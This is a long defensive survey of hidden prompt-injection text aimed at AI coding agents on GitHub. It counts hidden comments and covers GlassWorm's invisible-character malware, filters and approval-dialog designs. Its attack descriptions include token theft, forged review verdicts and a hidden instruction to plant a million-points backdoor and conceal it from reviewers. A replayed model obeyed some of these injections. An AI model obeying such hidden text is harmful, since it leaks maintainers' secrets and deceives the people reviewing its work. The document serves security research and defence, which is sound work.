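A more realistic test would run real attacks against complete agents, as Nakibly and Babo did with hidden text from GitHub, but it still wouldn't include the reviewer. Chang and colleagues point out that showing hidden text to a user doesn't mean the user will understand or reject it. For example, if an approval dialog displayed a box for every tag character, the reviewer would see twelve boxes in place of "Reply VIOLET". They would know that something was there but couldn't read the instruction.

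## What has been found in public repositories

Controlled tests can measure how a model reacts to planted text, but they don't show how often strangers plant it, because the researchers plant it themselves. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo published the first large count of hidden text addressed to AI agents on GitHub. They found a fair amount, nearly all of it benign.

### How the researchers searched GitHub

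Most of the data is a complete record of the public issues and pull requests (proposed changes to a project's files) created between 1 June and 30 September 2026, about 95.1 million items. About 47.6 million more items, including comments, came from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, and date back as far as August 2025. These two sources total 142.7 million items. The data also includes the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like.

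Searching this material for telltale phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, produces many false alarms. The researchers searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases. After they set aside text from AI review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. In 53 cases, ordinary English happened to match a phrase, and another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. Google had the same problem when it scanned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, where many matches came from articles and research papers about prompt injection.

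Nakibly and Babo therefore searched for hidden text rather than particular wording. Their program extracted HTML comments from issues, pull requests and comments, skipping those inside code blocks because GitHub displays them. It also discarded the standard markers that well-known automated tools leave behind. After this filtering, about 4.9 million items, or 3.4%, contained hidden text.

Most of that text had nothing to do with AI. An OpenAI model screened it and flagged 34,448 items that might be addressed to an agent. A stronger model re-examined those and kept 13,141. Because the text might contain attacks, the researchers marked it as data and told both models never to follow any instructions in it.

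The next check removed items whose only hidden text came from a project template, which made up 60% of what was left. Many projects have templates for new issues and pull requests, and GitHub copies the whole template into each one, including any hidden comments. If a template has a hidden comment telling agents to identify themselves, it looks as if every contributor had hidden that instruction. The researchers found 7,890 such items by comparing the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025.

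The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand and confirmed 2,281. The rejected items included 1,901 that the models had misread or that owners had written to test their own agents. Another 1,028 were markers that only ordinary software read or for which the researchers found no reader.

The models were especially bad at recognising attacks. They labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those. The reviewers also found 11 attacks that the models had put in a milder category, bringing the total to 43. Counting attacks by the models' labels alone would have given a figure about 24 times too high. The true number may still be higher than 43, because the reviewers could not recover attacks the models had missed entirely.

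### Mostly friendly instructions

The 2,281 findings come from 435 repositories and amount to about 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo sorted them by purpose.

| Purpose | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims an issue so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for Copilot to write its review in Japanese |
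| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 | 15% | "AI/LLM agents: Do not edit the HUMAN section" |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A forged note tells an agent that an issue has already passed review |

Agents post the coordination messages where other agents can read them. In one project, aidevops, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden comment, then waits eight seconds and rereads the discussion. If several agents have posted claims, the one with the earliest claim takes the issue. People with a role in the relevant project wrote 94% of the findings in this category, and most of the rest came from the projects' own automated accounts.

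Anyone who can comment on a public issue can type the same markers. The researchers found 47, in 10 projects, that recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check, which an attacker would have good reason to forge. This is a plausible weakness, but they didn't examine whether the software that reads the markers also checks who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a marker a project actually used.

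About 40% of the text in the steering category sets the language, tone or format of a team's AI reviewer. Around 11% consists of plans written for an agent and hidden from human reviewers. One such plan, in a pull request in the Python project pandas-stubs, is labelled "invisible to human reviewers" and explains how to split the change into five smaller ones. The plan is harmless, but hiding it means that a person and an agent can review the same change with different information. A further 6% is promotion. The screenpipe project asks agents to put its header on every source file they create or edit, even in other projects.

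More than half of the restrictions in the four-month crawl tell agents to keep out of the parts of a pull request meant for people. The OpenHands projects do this so that a person vouches for the testing. About a third of the restrictions ask agents to identify themselves. Only 4% are traps, such as a request for any automated agent to add three robot emojis to the title.

### The 43 attacks

Attacks made up about one in 3.3 million issues, pull requests and comments. Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues. Attackers addressed 24 of them to a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually a triage agent, which sorts and labels new issues. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Nine named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had apparently studied the project's public workflow files.

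The most common goal, in 19 attacks, was to steal secrets such as access tokens. In July 2026 someone opened an issue in Gemini CLI's repository that looked like an ordinary startup crash report. It contained hidden instructions in a comment for the project's agent for spotting duplicate issues to copy an access token, in disguised form, to a place where a later step might reveal it.

Eight attacks were meant to change an agent's verdict, for instance by claiming that an issue had already passed review. The other 16 were meant to get an agent to do something else for the attacker's benefit. One of these targeted a small game bot whose owner had a coding agent build features that players requested. A player requested a new command and, in a comment hidden from the owner, told the agent to make the command also give that player a million points whenever anyone used it. The player also told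 the agent to disguise this in the code and keep it secret during review.

One account was responsible for eleven of these 16. It filed a nearly identical issue in each of eleven repositories it owned, asking any agent that worked on the issue to star all the account's projects, follow the account and copy the repository before fixing anything. Excluding these issues leaves 32 attacks, three-quarters of them aimed at a specific agent run by the project.

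Some of the attackers may have been security researchers. Six of the attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these because the services can also receive real secrets. Their count includes every attempt they confirmed, whether or not it did any harm. The attackers mostly weren't using throwaway accounts. For the 35 attacks posted from accounts that still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack.

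On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight that had disappeared were copies of the star-collecting issue, which the account that posted them had removed. Only one of the targeted projects, Microsoft's wassette, had deleted the item. Other maintainers had closed some of the issues, but an agent can still read the text of a closed issue.

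Four more attacks were in READMEs, but these were two distinct texts, each found in both a repository and a renamed copy of it. One instructed language models to buy a certain kind of token. The other instructed coding agents to carry out a long installation without asking the user for confirmation. To check whether attacks were more common in less popular projects, the researchers scanned another 250,000 READMEs from repositories created in one week of October 2026 and found no attacks.

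### Why the rate doubled

Between June and September 2026 the rate of findings in new issues and pull requests rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million. GitHub itself was growing quickly, with 55% more new items in September than in June, but the rate already allows for that. Dividing the monthly counts by purpose shows where the increase came from. (The June figures don't quite add up because of rounding.)

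| Month in 2026 | All findings per million | Coordination per million | Everything else per million | Number of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 15 |
| July | 9.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 5 |
| August | 14.7 | 3.5 | 11.2 | 8 |
| September | 15.4 | 10.1 | 5.3 | 4 |

Projects coordinating their own agents account for nearly all of the rise. Everything else jumped in August, partly because of a burst of defensive text, but was about as common in September as in June. Attacks fell from 15 in June to 4 in September, but only because June's count includes the eleven copies of one issue. These numbers are too small to show whether attacks are becoming more or less common.

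### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether the attacks could have worked, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 to five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI. Each model acted as the targeted agent, with dummy tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which tools the model tried to use in a single response, but executed none of the calls. Every model received each item twice, once in full and once without its HTML comments, for a total of 430 runs.

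Four of the five models never complied. The fifth, Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out all or part of 8 attacks, or 19%. It complied with half of the attempts to forge a verdict and 4 of the 19 attempts to steal secrets, but none of the 16 side jobs. Eleven of the side jobs had nearly the same text, which lowers its overall rate. Counting those eleven as one attack would give 8 out of 33, or 24%.

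Seven of Luna's eight failures came when it was playing a triage agent. These failures matter because a triage agent may have to read every new issue, which gives a project good reason to choose a small, fast model.

The other models obeyed none of the attacks, which is encouraging but not conclusive. A model with a 5% chance of obeying each attack would still resist all 43 independent attempts about 11% of the time. The test also covered only the first response, while a real agent may take many steps. The researchers wrote their own short system prompts, which may have been easier or harder to subvert than the real projects' prompts.

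Opus resisted the injection by returning an empty answer in 22 of the 43 full runs, and Sonnet did so in 16. An empty answer prevents the theft of a token, but it also leaves the issue unsorted, so an outsider could perhaps use a hidden comment just to stop an agent from working. Sonnet explicitly flagged the injection in 24 other runs, which is more useful to a maintainer.

No model complied once the researchers removed the HTML comments, but the study's design made this result almost certain. The census had looked for attacks only in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed every instruction. The scoring rule also counted an action as compliance only if the model did not take it when the comments were missing. The result confirms that filtering out HTML comments would stop these 43 attacks, but it is not evidence about attacks in visible text or invisible characters. The filter would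 also delete all the friendly messages, so the researchers recommend filtering by author instead.

### Is invisible Unicode really rare?

Many of the product demonstrations use invisible characters, but the census found almost none that carried instructions. This finding is based on READMEs, which the researchers checked for several hiding methods. They found hidden text for agents in the READMEs of 107 repositories. The text was hidden in HTML comments in 105 of them, with page styling in one, and with tag characters in one. The tag characters encoded an instruction for language models to praise every change by a particular contributor.

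The evidence on READMEs is good. The researchers found invisible Unicode in 1,777 of the two million files and decoded all of it by hand. Nearly all of it had an ordinary explanation, such as emoji, Persian and Arabic spelling, or leftovers from copying and pasting. Most of the decoded messages were demonstrations in security-testing projects.

There is no such evidence for issues, pull requests and comments, because the detector extracted only HTML comments there and would have missed any instructions in tag characters. Nakibly and Babo argue that the READMEs suggest it missed little. But maintainers write READMEs, while outsiders wrote most of the attacks in issues, and an outsider who knows that a project removes HTML comments has a reason to try another method. Attacks are also such a small part of the total that even a small gap could matter a great deal. If other methods were as common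 in issues as in READMEs, the detector would have missed about 43 findings, as many as the attacks it found, though this estimate is very rough because it is based on only two READMEs. The researchers kept the text of the 95.1 million items in their crawl and could settle the question by running the README detector on it.

Outside public repositories, attackers have used tag characters on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) described a high-volume phishing campaign that inserted these characters, which people can't see, into words such as "funding" so that email filters would not recognise the words. The characters carried no message for a model.

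The census also leaves out injections in plain sight, such as an instruction in an issue's title. It doesn't cover code, commit messages (the notes that accompany changes) or agent instruction files, so it would not have found the rules file that Karliner used against Cursor and Copilot. It also undercounts comments, because GH Archive captures only a fraction of GitHub's activity. In August 2026, the archive held about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own crawl.

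### The open web

Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 findings per million with roughly 13 per million pages on the open web, a figure they take from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. The web figure is probably a little high. The 15,387 injections confirmed in that study include 3,312 found by searching for suspicious phrases in two search engines for internet-connected machines. The other 12,075 came from a sample of 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, or about 10 per million.

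Even the corrected rates aren't really comparable. The web researchers searched for known phrases and included visible text, while the GitHub researchers counted only hidden text, whatever its wording. The units also differ in size, since an item on GitHub may be a one-line comment and a web address may lead to a long page. A website can also repeat one instruction on thousands of pages, and all 12,075 injections in the Common Crawl sample came from 285 hosts.

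The web injections and the GitHub findings also differed in purpose. More than half of the web injections were meant to disrupt automated readers, and the most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content or to make them reveal themselves. Only 13 of the 15,387 were meant to extract data. On GitHub, where the total was much smaller, 19 findings were meant to steal secrets, perhaps because agents there often hold credentials.

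People also hid the text in different places. About half of the web injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page. A person posting on GitHub can't control those headers. Only 356 of the injections were in HTML comments. The phrase search would have missed an instruction written in tag characters. Neither study therefore shows how common such instructions are outside READMEs.

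### GlassWorm: hidden code in real attacks

Criminals have used invisible characters on GitHub to hide code from people rather than to give instructions to a model. The best-documented case is GlassWorm, malware that the security company Koi exposed in October 2025 in extensions for VS Code and related editors. It stole developers' passwords and access tokens, targeted their cryptocurrency wallets, and used the stolen accounts to infect more software.

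*Glassworm Is Back* (Makari, 2026) describes how the attackers encoded a program in variation selectors inside what looked like an empty string. A few lines of ordinary, visible code decoded the program and ran it. No language model was involved, so GlassWorm is not evidence of whether an agent would obey hidden text. It does show that attackers found the difference between displayed and stored text useful enough to rely on for months.

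Makari's company, Aikido, had found the same trick in JavaScript packages in March 2025. A year later, Makari searched GitHub for the visible decoder and found at least 151 matching repositories, which the attackers had apparently altered between 3 and 9 March 2026. The true number was higher, since some affected repositories were already gone. The attackers surrounded the hidden code with small, believable changes, such as bug fixes and documentation edits, that matched each project's style.

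He writes that the characters are invisible in virtually every editor and code-review screen. That may be too strong, because GitHub had introduced its warning about hidden Unicode ten months earlier. He doesn't mention whether the warning appeared on these files. An attentive reviewer could also have noticed the decoder, which was in plain view and did a lot of processing on text that seemed to be empty.

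GlassWorm also reached the tools that coding agents use. Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* (2026) describes a copy of a real MCP server that the attackers published on 12 March, with the hidden program added after 26 lines of normal setup code. A developer who installed it would have run the malware directly, giving it access to the same passwords and files as the coding tool. In November 2025 the attackers had temporarily switched from invisible characters to compiled programs, which are hard for people to read anyway.

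On 26 May 2026 CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation cut the attackers off from the infected machines. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) reports more than 300 poisoned GitHub repositories, but not how many contained invisible characters. The attackers had used stolen credentials to write directly to the projects' main versions, so they didn't need a reviewer's approval. Any invisible characters in those repositories would have helped mainly afterwards, by making the malicious code harder for the owners to find.

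## Marking or removing hidden characters

Software can warn that a text contains hidden characters, show a symbol or code where each one sits, or remove them before the model reads the text. Warnings and symbols help only a person who is looking at the right screen. Removal works even when nobody is looking, but it can damage legitimate text and destroy evidence. Removal is usually better when an agent is reading an issue filed by a stranger, but a project owner searching for code like GlassWorm's needs to see the characters.

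### GitHub's warning

GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) introduced a notice on files whose direction controls could make code appear in a misleading order. In May 2025, GitHub announced a broader warning for files on github.com that contain hidden Unicode text, noting that AI in particular may interpret these files differently from how they look.

GitHub's warning protects a person who opens the file on its website. The announcement doesn't mention issues, comments or the page for reviewing proposed changes, where Karliner had found the characters invisible. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Custom Instructions and Risks* likewise describes the warning as a change to the web interface. An agent that reads a copy of the file on the developer's disk receives the characters without the warning. It is unclear whether GitHub has since extended the warning to its review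 pages. In March 2026 Makari still thought that almost every code-review screen hid these characters.

When the warning appears, GitHub advises readers to open the file in an editor that shows the characters and check that they are necessary, but a reviewer who doesn't read Persian can't easily tell whether a non-joiner belongs in a Persian word. False alarms are also likely to be common. Nakibly and Babo found invisible Unicode in 1,777 popular READMEs, one of which contained an instruction for agents that read it. They also reviewed 587 cases from newly created repositories and found no injections. If the warning appeared on every such file, people would soon ignore it. Exempting ordinary emoji would help, and GitHub may already do so, but its announcement doesn't list the characters that trigger the warning.

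The warning also does nothing to reveal HTML comments, which held nearly all the hidden text for agents in those READMEs.

### Highlighting in the editor

GitHub recommends inspecting a flagged file in VS Code because the editor highlights hidden characters by default. Visual Studio Code's *October 2021 (version 1.62)* (2021) made direction controls visible, and Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) added highlighting for all "uncommon invisible characters in source code". Developers can see exactly where each character is, which is more useful than a warning about the whole file.

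But according to the November release notes, VS Code did not highlight hidden characters in Markdown documents by default. This omission was minor in 2021, when people mostly worried about deceptive program code, but it matters much more now that developers write agents' instructions in Markdown. Visual Studio Code's *September 2025 (version 1.105)* (2025) announced default support for AGENTS.md, a Markdown file that gives agents context and instructions for a project. Copilot's custom instructions and most agents' skills are also in Markdown. Under the 2021 default, a reviewer who followed GitHub's advice and opened one of these files in VS Code might still have seen nothing unusual.

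The release notes for the two later revisions of the feature don't mention this exception, and it is unclear whether it still applies in December 2026. Developers can check by saving harmless test text, such as the two brackets from Language Log, in a Markdown file and opening it. They can also turn on the highlighting in the editor's settings.

Visual Studio Code revised its highlighting twice to reduce false alarms. Its *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) let users allow characters common in particular languages, with the languages of the editor and operating system allowed by default. Its *February 2022 (version 1.65)* (2022) stopped the editor from highlighting an invisible character when the letters around it clearly belong to a non-ASCII script, so a non-joiner in Persian text gets no highlight. An add-on called *vscode gremlins*, however, marks every non-joiner with a red bar, so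 a page of normal Persian would be full of them.

The context rule is much better for people who write in Persian, but as worded, it would also exempt a hidden message placed inside a Persian word. VS Code recommends a stricter setting, Restricted Mode, for reviewing source code from untrusted projects. This mode highlights every non-ASCII character, so it would reveal the hidden message but also mark every Persian letter around it.

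The release notes describe all of this as a feature of the editor. They don't mention the chat panel or approval dialogs, which may not mark the same characters.

How a program displays the characters also matters, because nobody can read a row of identical boxes. Language Log listed its test message by code point and name, so the "g" in "Language" appears as 0xE0067, "TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER G". This is precise but slow to read. The best display for a person is probably the decoded text, labeled as hidden. The scanner that Rehberger published with Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* does this for runs of tag characters, but it reports only the presence of other kinds of invisible character.

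### Removal before the model reads the text

Removing hidden characters helps even users who never open the source. Embrace The Red advised Amp's developers to strip or neutralise tag characters before processing any input. In the Windsurf report, Rehberger suggested making the characters visible, but thought removing them was probably more practical. He noted that many applications remove them before and after the model runs. Removing them from the output stops a model from writing private data invisibly into a link, as Microsoft 365 Copilot did in his 2024 demonstration.

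GitHub documents a filter of this kind for Copilot cloud agent, but only for text that users submit, so this isn't evidence that other Copilot products clean the files they read. Algeria Tech News' *A New Class of Developer Tool Exploitation* reports that after Roi Nisimi of Orca Security disclosed an attack called RoguePilot, GitHub addressed another way hidden comments reached Copilot as prompts.

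The best evidence on Claude Code comes from an outside test. In early 2026 Rehberger added invisible instructions to a legitimate skill from OpenAI's public collection. Claude Code followed them and ran a command, although Rehberger had turned on automatic approval for the demonstration. When he tried again on 10 February, Claude Code consistently detected the characters and refused. He couldn't tell whether this change was deliberate, and the Claude website did not have the same protection for skills. He had also made the attack work in GitHub Copilot with a Claude 4.5 model.

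A refusal like Claude Code's protects the user from the hidden instruction but interrupts the work. Removing the hidden characters would let the agent continue with the visible part of the skill. But if the tool removes them silently, the user may never learn that someone tampered with the skill, and may pass it on to a colleague whose tool has no filter. A filter should therefore report what it removed.

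### One line through several filters

Suppose a line in a project's notes contains the flag of Wales, the Persian word for "update" and the English word "ok". Someone has added "Hi" after "ok" in invisible tag characters. The flag takes seven code points and the Persian word six, including its non-joiner. With "ok", two spaces and the hidden "Hi", the line has 19 code points, of which nine are invisible.

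| Filter | Flag | Persian word | Hidden "Hi" | Code points left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wales | "update" | Stays | 19 |
| Remove every invisible character | Plain black flag | The name "Behrooz" | Removed | 10 |
| Remove every tag character | Plain black flag | "update" | Removed | 11 |
| Remove tag characters outside recognised flags | Wales | "update" | Removed | 17 |

Filtering out all hidden characters removes the greeting but changes the meaning of the line. Filtering out only tag characters leaves the Persian word intact but still damages the flag, which depends on them.

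The last filter keeps a run of tag characters only if the run follows a black flag, spells the code for England, Scotland or Wales, and ends with the cancel tag. Without the check on the code, an attacker could hide words between the flag and the cancel tag.

The same approach can protect other legitimate sequences. A variation selector can stay if Unicode lists its combination with the character before it. The long runs of selectors in GlassWorm would fail that test. A non-joiner can stay between two Persian letters. This leaves a small gap, because some Persian letters never connect to the next one, so a non-joiner after them makes no visible difference. An attacker could encode a bit by including or omitting each of these non-joiners. But hiding a message this way would take a lot of Persian text, and the model would have to work out the code.

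Some tools use a simple count instead. Rehberger's scanner gives a high rating to a run of more than ten tag characters, or to a file with more than 100 scattered through it. The flag of Wales, with six, and the two-character greeting would not get a high rating. "Reply VIOLET", the instruction in Graves's experiment, has twelve and would only just exceed the limit. When Rehberger scanned two public collections of skills, he found ordinary emoji and some test cases for security scanners, but no sign of a hidden instruction. A threshold makes sense for a scanner that decides which files a person should look at first, but checking the pattern is safer for a filter that protects a model, since short instructions can also do harm.

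### Whose hidden notes should reach the agent

HTML comments are harder to filter by pattern, because a harmless instruction and an attack can have the same form. Removing all HTML comments stopped every attack that Nakibly and Babo replayed. Doing so would also have removed the other 2,238 messages for agents that they found in issues, pull requests and comments, or about 52 for every attack.

Nakibly and Babo therefore propose filtering by author. A project would remove hidden text posted by outsiders and keep what its own members and bots wrote. Their data suggests this would work fairly well. Outsiders posted 30 of the 43 attacks, while people connected with the projects or the projects' bots wrote nearly all the coordination messages.

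The filter would need care because GitHub's author labels don't always show who belongs to a project. GitHub labels organisation members who keep their membership private as "contributors", the same label it gives outside contributors. About a fifth of the coordination messages came from accounts with this label, and the researchers had to check the projects' histories to confirm that project leads had written them. A filter that trusted only owners, members and collaborators would have deleted those messages. None of the attacks in this sample came from a contributor, so trusting that label as well would have let no additional attacks through, but an attacker could get the label by first contributing a typo fix.

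Templates complicate this further, because an author filter would treat the template comments in an outsider's pull request as the outsider's own words. The filter could compare the text with the template, as the researchers did, but it would have to require an exact match. One of their rules accepted text that contained the whole template and was up to twice as long, which is reasonable for counting but in a security filter would let an outsider add text as long as the template.

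The account that posts a message may also not belong to the person who wrote it. The game bot filed players' requests as issues on their behalf, so a filter that trusted the project's own bot would have kept the hidden request for a million points. Messages from stolen accounts, which GlassWorm's operators used, would also get past the filter.

The remaining 13 attacks came from repository owners' accounts, including the eleven star-collecting issues, which targeted other people's agents. When a visitor's agent reads a project, the project's owner is an outsider to the visitor, so the filter has to start from the people the visitor trusts.

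GitHub already applies a stricter author rule to Copilot cloud agent, which never receives comments, hidden or visible, from people without write access to the repository. Only someone with write access can start the agent, but a stranger may have written the issue they assign to it. GitHub has acknowledged that it can then be unclear whose direction the agent is following. Removing hidden text from the issue is a sensible extra precaution, even though it also deletes hidden notes from the project's own members.

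The objection that removal breaks existing workflows is strongest for projects that already rely on hidden comments, and weaker as a reason to build new workflows around them. Nakibly and Babo recommend that anything granting permission use a visible signal only maintainers can set, such as a label. Tag characters require no such compromise, because a tool can keep those used in a few flag emoji and remove all others, whoever wrote them.

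### When only the screen gets the clean copy

A developer might try to solve the problem by removing hidden characters from the text that the application displays. This makes the problem worse if the model still receives the original. In the example above, the displayed copy might have 10 code points and the model's copy 19. The reviewer could no longer find the greeting by pasting the line into a decoder or counting its characters, and highlighting would have nothing to mark. Rashidi's simulated review view had this fault because it removed the invisible characters only from the reviewer's copy.

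The application should clean the text once and use that version for both the screen and the model. It can store the original separately in case someone needs to investigate.

Filtered code also needs a visible note of what was removed, because the computer runs the original file regardless of what the model reads. If a filter deleted GlassWorm's variation selectors without such a note before an agent reviewed the package, the agent would see the same apparently empty string as a human reviewer. A short note giving the number and kind of characters removed would alert the agent without passing on their contents. Decoding the characters for the model would be riskier, since a hidden instruction would then reach it in plain English.

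An agent that edits files can also make a filter's mistakes permanent. If it rewrites the whole file from a badly cleaned copy, it will save "Behrooz" where the author wrote "update". To avoid this, the application could apply the agent's changes to the original file and leave untouched lines as they were.

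## Approval screens that show the whole action

Cleaning the text that a coding agent reads doesn't control what the agent does next. When an agent asks to send a message or run a command, the approval dialog has to show the whole action in a form that a person can check. Most of the changes needed are simple, and Cursor has already made one of the more important ones. But in a test with more than 1,000 people, most approved a dangerous command that was clearly visible, so a better dialog can only provide part of the protection.

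### What the protocol requires

Under the Model Context Protocol, applications that let users install a tool server on their own computer with one click must first show the exact command with all its arguments, "without truncation", warn that the command may be dangerous, and wait for the user to approve. Delimarsky (2025) proposed this rule in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, which now has final status. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* repeats the rule and recommends highlighting risky patterns, such as network operations or access to files outside the expected folders.

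The proposal, dated 22 July 2025, mentions that Cursor already had a consent dialog, although the dialog still left out the command's arguments. The rule doesn't clearly forbid Cursor's later single-line text box, since a developer could argue that a scrollable field truncates nothing. The rule would be clearer if it required the full text to be visible before the user can approve it.

For ordinary tool calls, however, the protocol still only recommends showing the inputs, as it did in Model Context Protocol (2024).

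### One long message, drawn twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to confirm a picnic with Sam. The agent prepares a message that begins with a 30-character greeting, continues with 300 spaces and ends with a 47-character shopping list from the user's notes. In a dialog with a single-line field 50 columns wide, the user might see this:

```
Send this message to Sam?

Message: [Hi Sam, see you at the picnic.                    ]

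                                     [Cancel]  [Allow]
```

A more complete dialog would show the same message like this:

```
Send message

To:      picnic@example.net (not in your contacts)
Length:  377 characters
Message:
  Hi Sam, see you at the picnic.
  [300 spaces]
  Shopping list: bread, apples, cheese, lemonade.

Agent's description (not checked): "Confirms with Sam"

                                     [Cancel]  [Allow]
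```

The dialog needs to wrap the text onto several lines and replace each long run of blanks with a short label that gives the count. With wrapping alone, a long run of spaces could still push the shopping list below the bottom of the box. The label brings the list up to the third line, however many spaces come before it. It should cover tabs and line breaks too. Short runs can stay as they are, since code uses them for indentation.

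An attacker might respond by breaking up the padding with an occasional full stop, so that no run is long enough to get a label. The total length would still look too long for a one-line greeting. Adversa AI suggests a length indicator with a button that shows the full command, as an alternative to wrapping the field or marking the blanks. On its own this seems the weakest of the three, because the user has to notice the number and then press the button. It is more useful for text too long for a dialog to display at once, where a note such as "lines 1 to 20 of 140" shows that there is more to read.

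The recipient line should show the address that the program will use and compare it with the user's contacts. A file's real destination may differ from the one written in the command. Adversa AI describes an attack called SymJack, in which the user approves copying a file to one place but a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) sends the copy elsewhere. The dialog would have to follow the link and show where it leads. Code uploads need even more context. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that the same upload can be routine or a leak depending on where it lands, and describes a check of whether the receiving repository is public, private or trusted.

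The dialog should also show the data that will be sent, not just the name of the file that contains it. If the shopping list were an attachment, the user would need to be able to open it before approving. The same applies to scripts. Antigravity's prompt named a script but did not show the upload inside it.

An agent's summary of an action can mislead the user, so the approval screen should show the summary separately from the action and label it as unverified.

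### Asking again after a change

Many approvals cover more than one action, so a dialog can be accurate when the user approves it but out of date a week later. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how this happened in Cursor. A project can include a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve each server once and then stored only the server's name.

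Someone with write access to a shared project could add a server with a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command. Cursor would run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. Researchers at the security company Check Point called the flaw MCPoison and reported it on 16 July 2025. Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but in the researchers' tests, any change to the configuration, even an added space, now brought up a new prompt.

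This rule works well because it doesn't depend on judging which changes matter. An exact comparison flags every edit, so a dangerous one can't be passed over as harmless, but it also triggers an unnecessary prompt when somebody tidies the file. Highlighting the difference in the prompt would improve it further, because a developer who approved a long command last month is unlikely to spot one altered word in it.

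However, the rule covers only the configuration, which stays the same if someone later replaces the program that the command starts. It also stays the same if a server changes a tool's description, as in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. Willison, writing about that case in April 2025, argued that applications should show users the original description and alert them if it changes.

An agent can also start using an unchanged tool for something quite different. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that attaches each approval to a set of limits instead of to the tool's name. If a user allows searches within a folder of sales documents, ConLeash permits more searches there but asks again if the agent tries to search the whole home folder. It compares each call with earlier approvals by what the call reads, where the output goes, how sensitive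 the data is, and what kind of action it takes, such as reading or deleting.

The researchers replayed 50 everyday work sessions from six developers and found that 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond the user's earlier approval. ConLeash detected 278 of these, or 95.5%. A standard "Always Allow" setting detected none, because it permits every later call to the same tool. The comparison somewhat favours ConLeash, because the researchers used ConLeash's definition of a limit to decide which calls went beyond approval.

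ConLeash also depends on a language model to classify each call, which took 4.69 seconds. The 8.2-millisecond overhead reported in the paper's abstract covers only the rule check that follows. The design assumes that tool servers are not malicious, so the results don't show how well it would handle an attacker's server like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration.

### A dialog drawn from the action itself

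A dialog can meet all these requirements and still be wrong if its text comes from an agent that an attacker controls. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) calls the missing property Consent Integrity. The idea comes from research on digital signatures, where "what you see is what you sign" means the document on the screen must match the one the software signs. Some cryptocurrency hardware wallets apply this by displaying details directly from the transaction on their own small screen, so malicious software on the user's computer can't alter what it shows.

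Weng proposes a similar component for coding agents, a mediator that sits between the agent and the computer. The proposal has four conditions:

- The mediator draws the dialog from the actual action, not from the agent's account of it.
- The dialog reveals the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go and whether a command reads passwords or deletes files.
- The user sees and answers the dialog through a channel that the agent can't draw over or answer itself.
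- The approval applies only to that exact action.

To meet the last condition, the mediator computes a hash, a short code derived from the action's contents, and checks it again before the action runs. If the user approves a command that prints "Hi" and the agent then tries to run one that prints "Hello", the hashes differ and the mediator blocks the second command.

A command is harder to describe than a payment, which has an amount and a recipient. A command may combine several programs or start a script whose effects depend on its contents. Weng's mediator removes padding, undoes common encodings and reads local scripts that the command would run. It can't interpret every action, so Weng requires that when it can't determine what an action does, it must label the action "uninspectable" and ask the user, and never present it as safe.

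Weng built only part of this design, a Python program of about 500 lines that analyses commands, produces the text of the dialog and checks the hash. Weng assumed that there would also be a way to force every action through the mediator and a channel that keeps the agent away from the dialog. If an agent could run commands by another route, it would avoid the mediator completely, and if it could press the approval button, even an accurate dialog would give no protection. Weng tested the program on lists of commands, without connecting it to a commercial agent.

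### What the prototype caught and missed

One list came from GTFOBins, a public catalogue of ways to misuse standard Unix programs. The other came from tldr-pages, a community collection of examples of normal use. Weng compiled neither, which makes them a fairer test than the small set of attacks Weng wrote alongside the prototype, all of which it caught.

| | Known abuses | Ordinary commands |
|---|---|---|
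| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
| Passed without a prompt | 10.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompt marked "uninspectable" | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompt with a specific warning | 30.5% | 8.9% |

The prototype stopped 90.0% of the abuses, but it stopped an even larger share of the ordinary commands. For most of the abuses, it could only label the command "uninspectable", meaning that it couldn't interpret it. It applied that label even more often to ordinary commands, so a user would learn very little from it.

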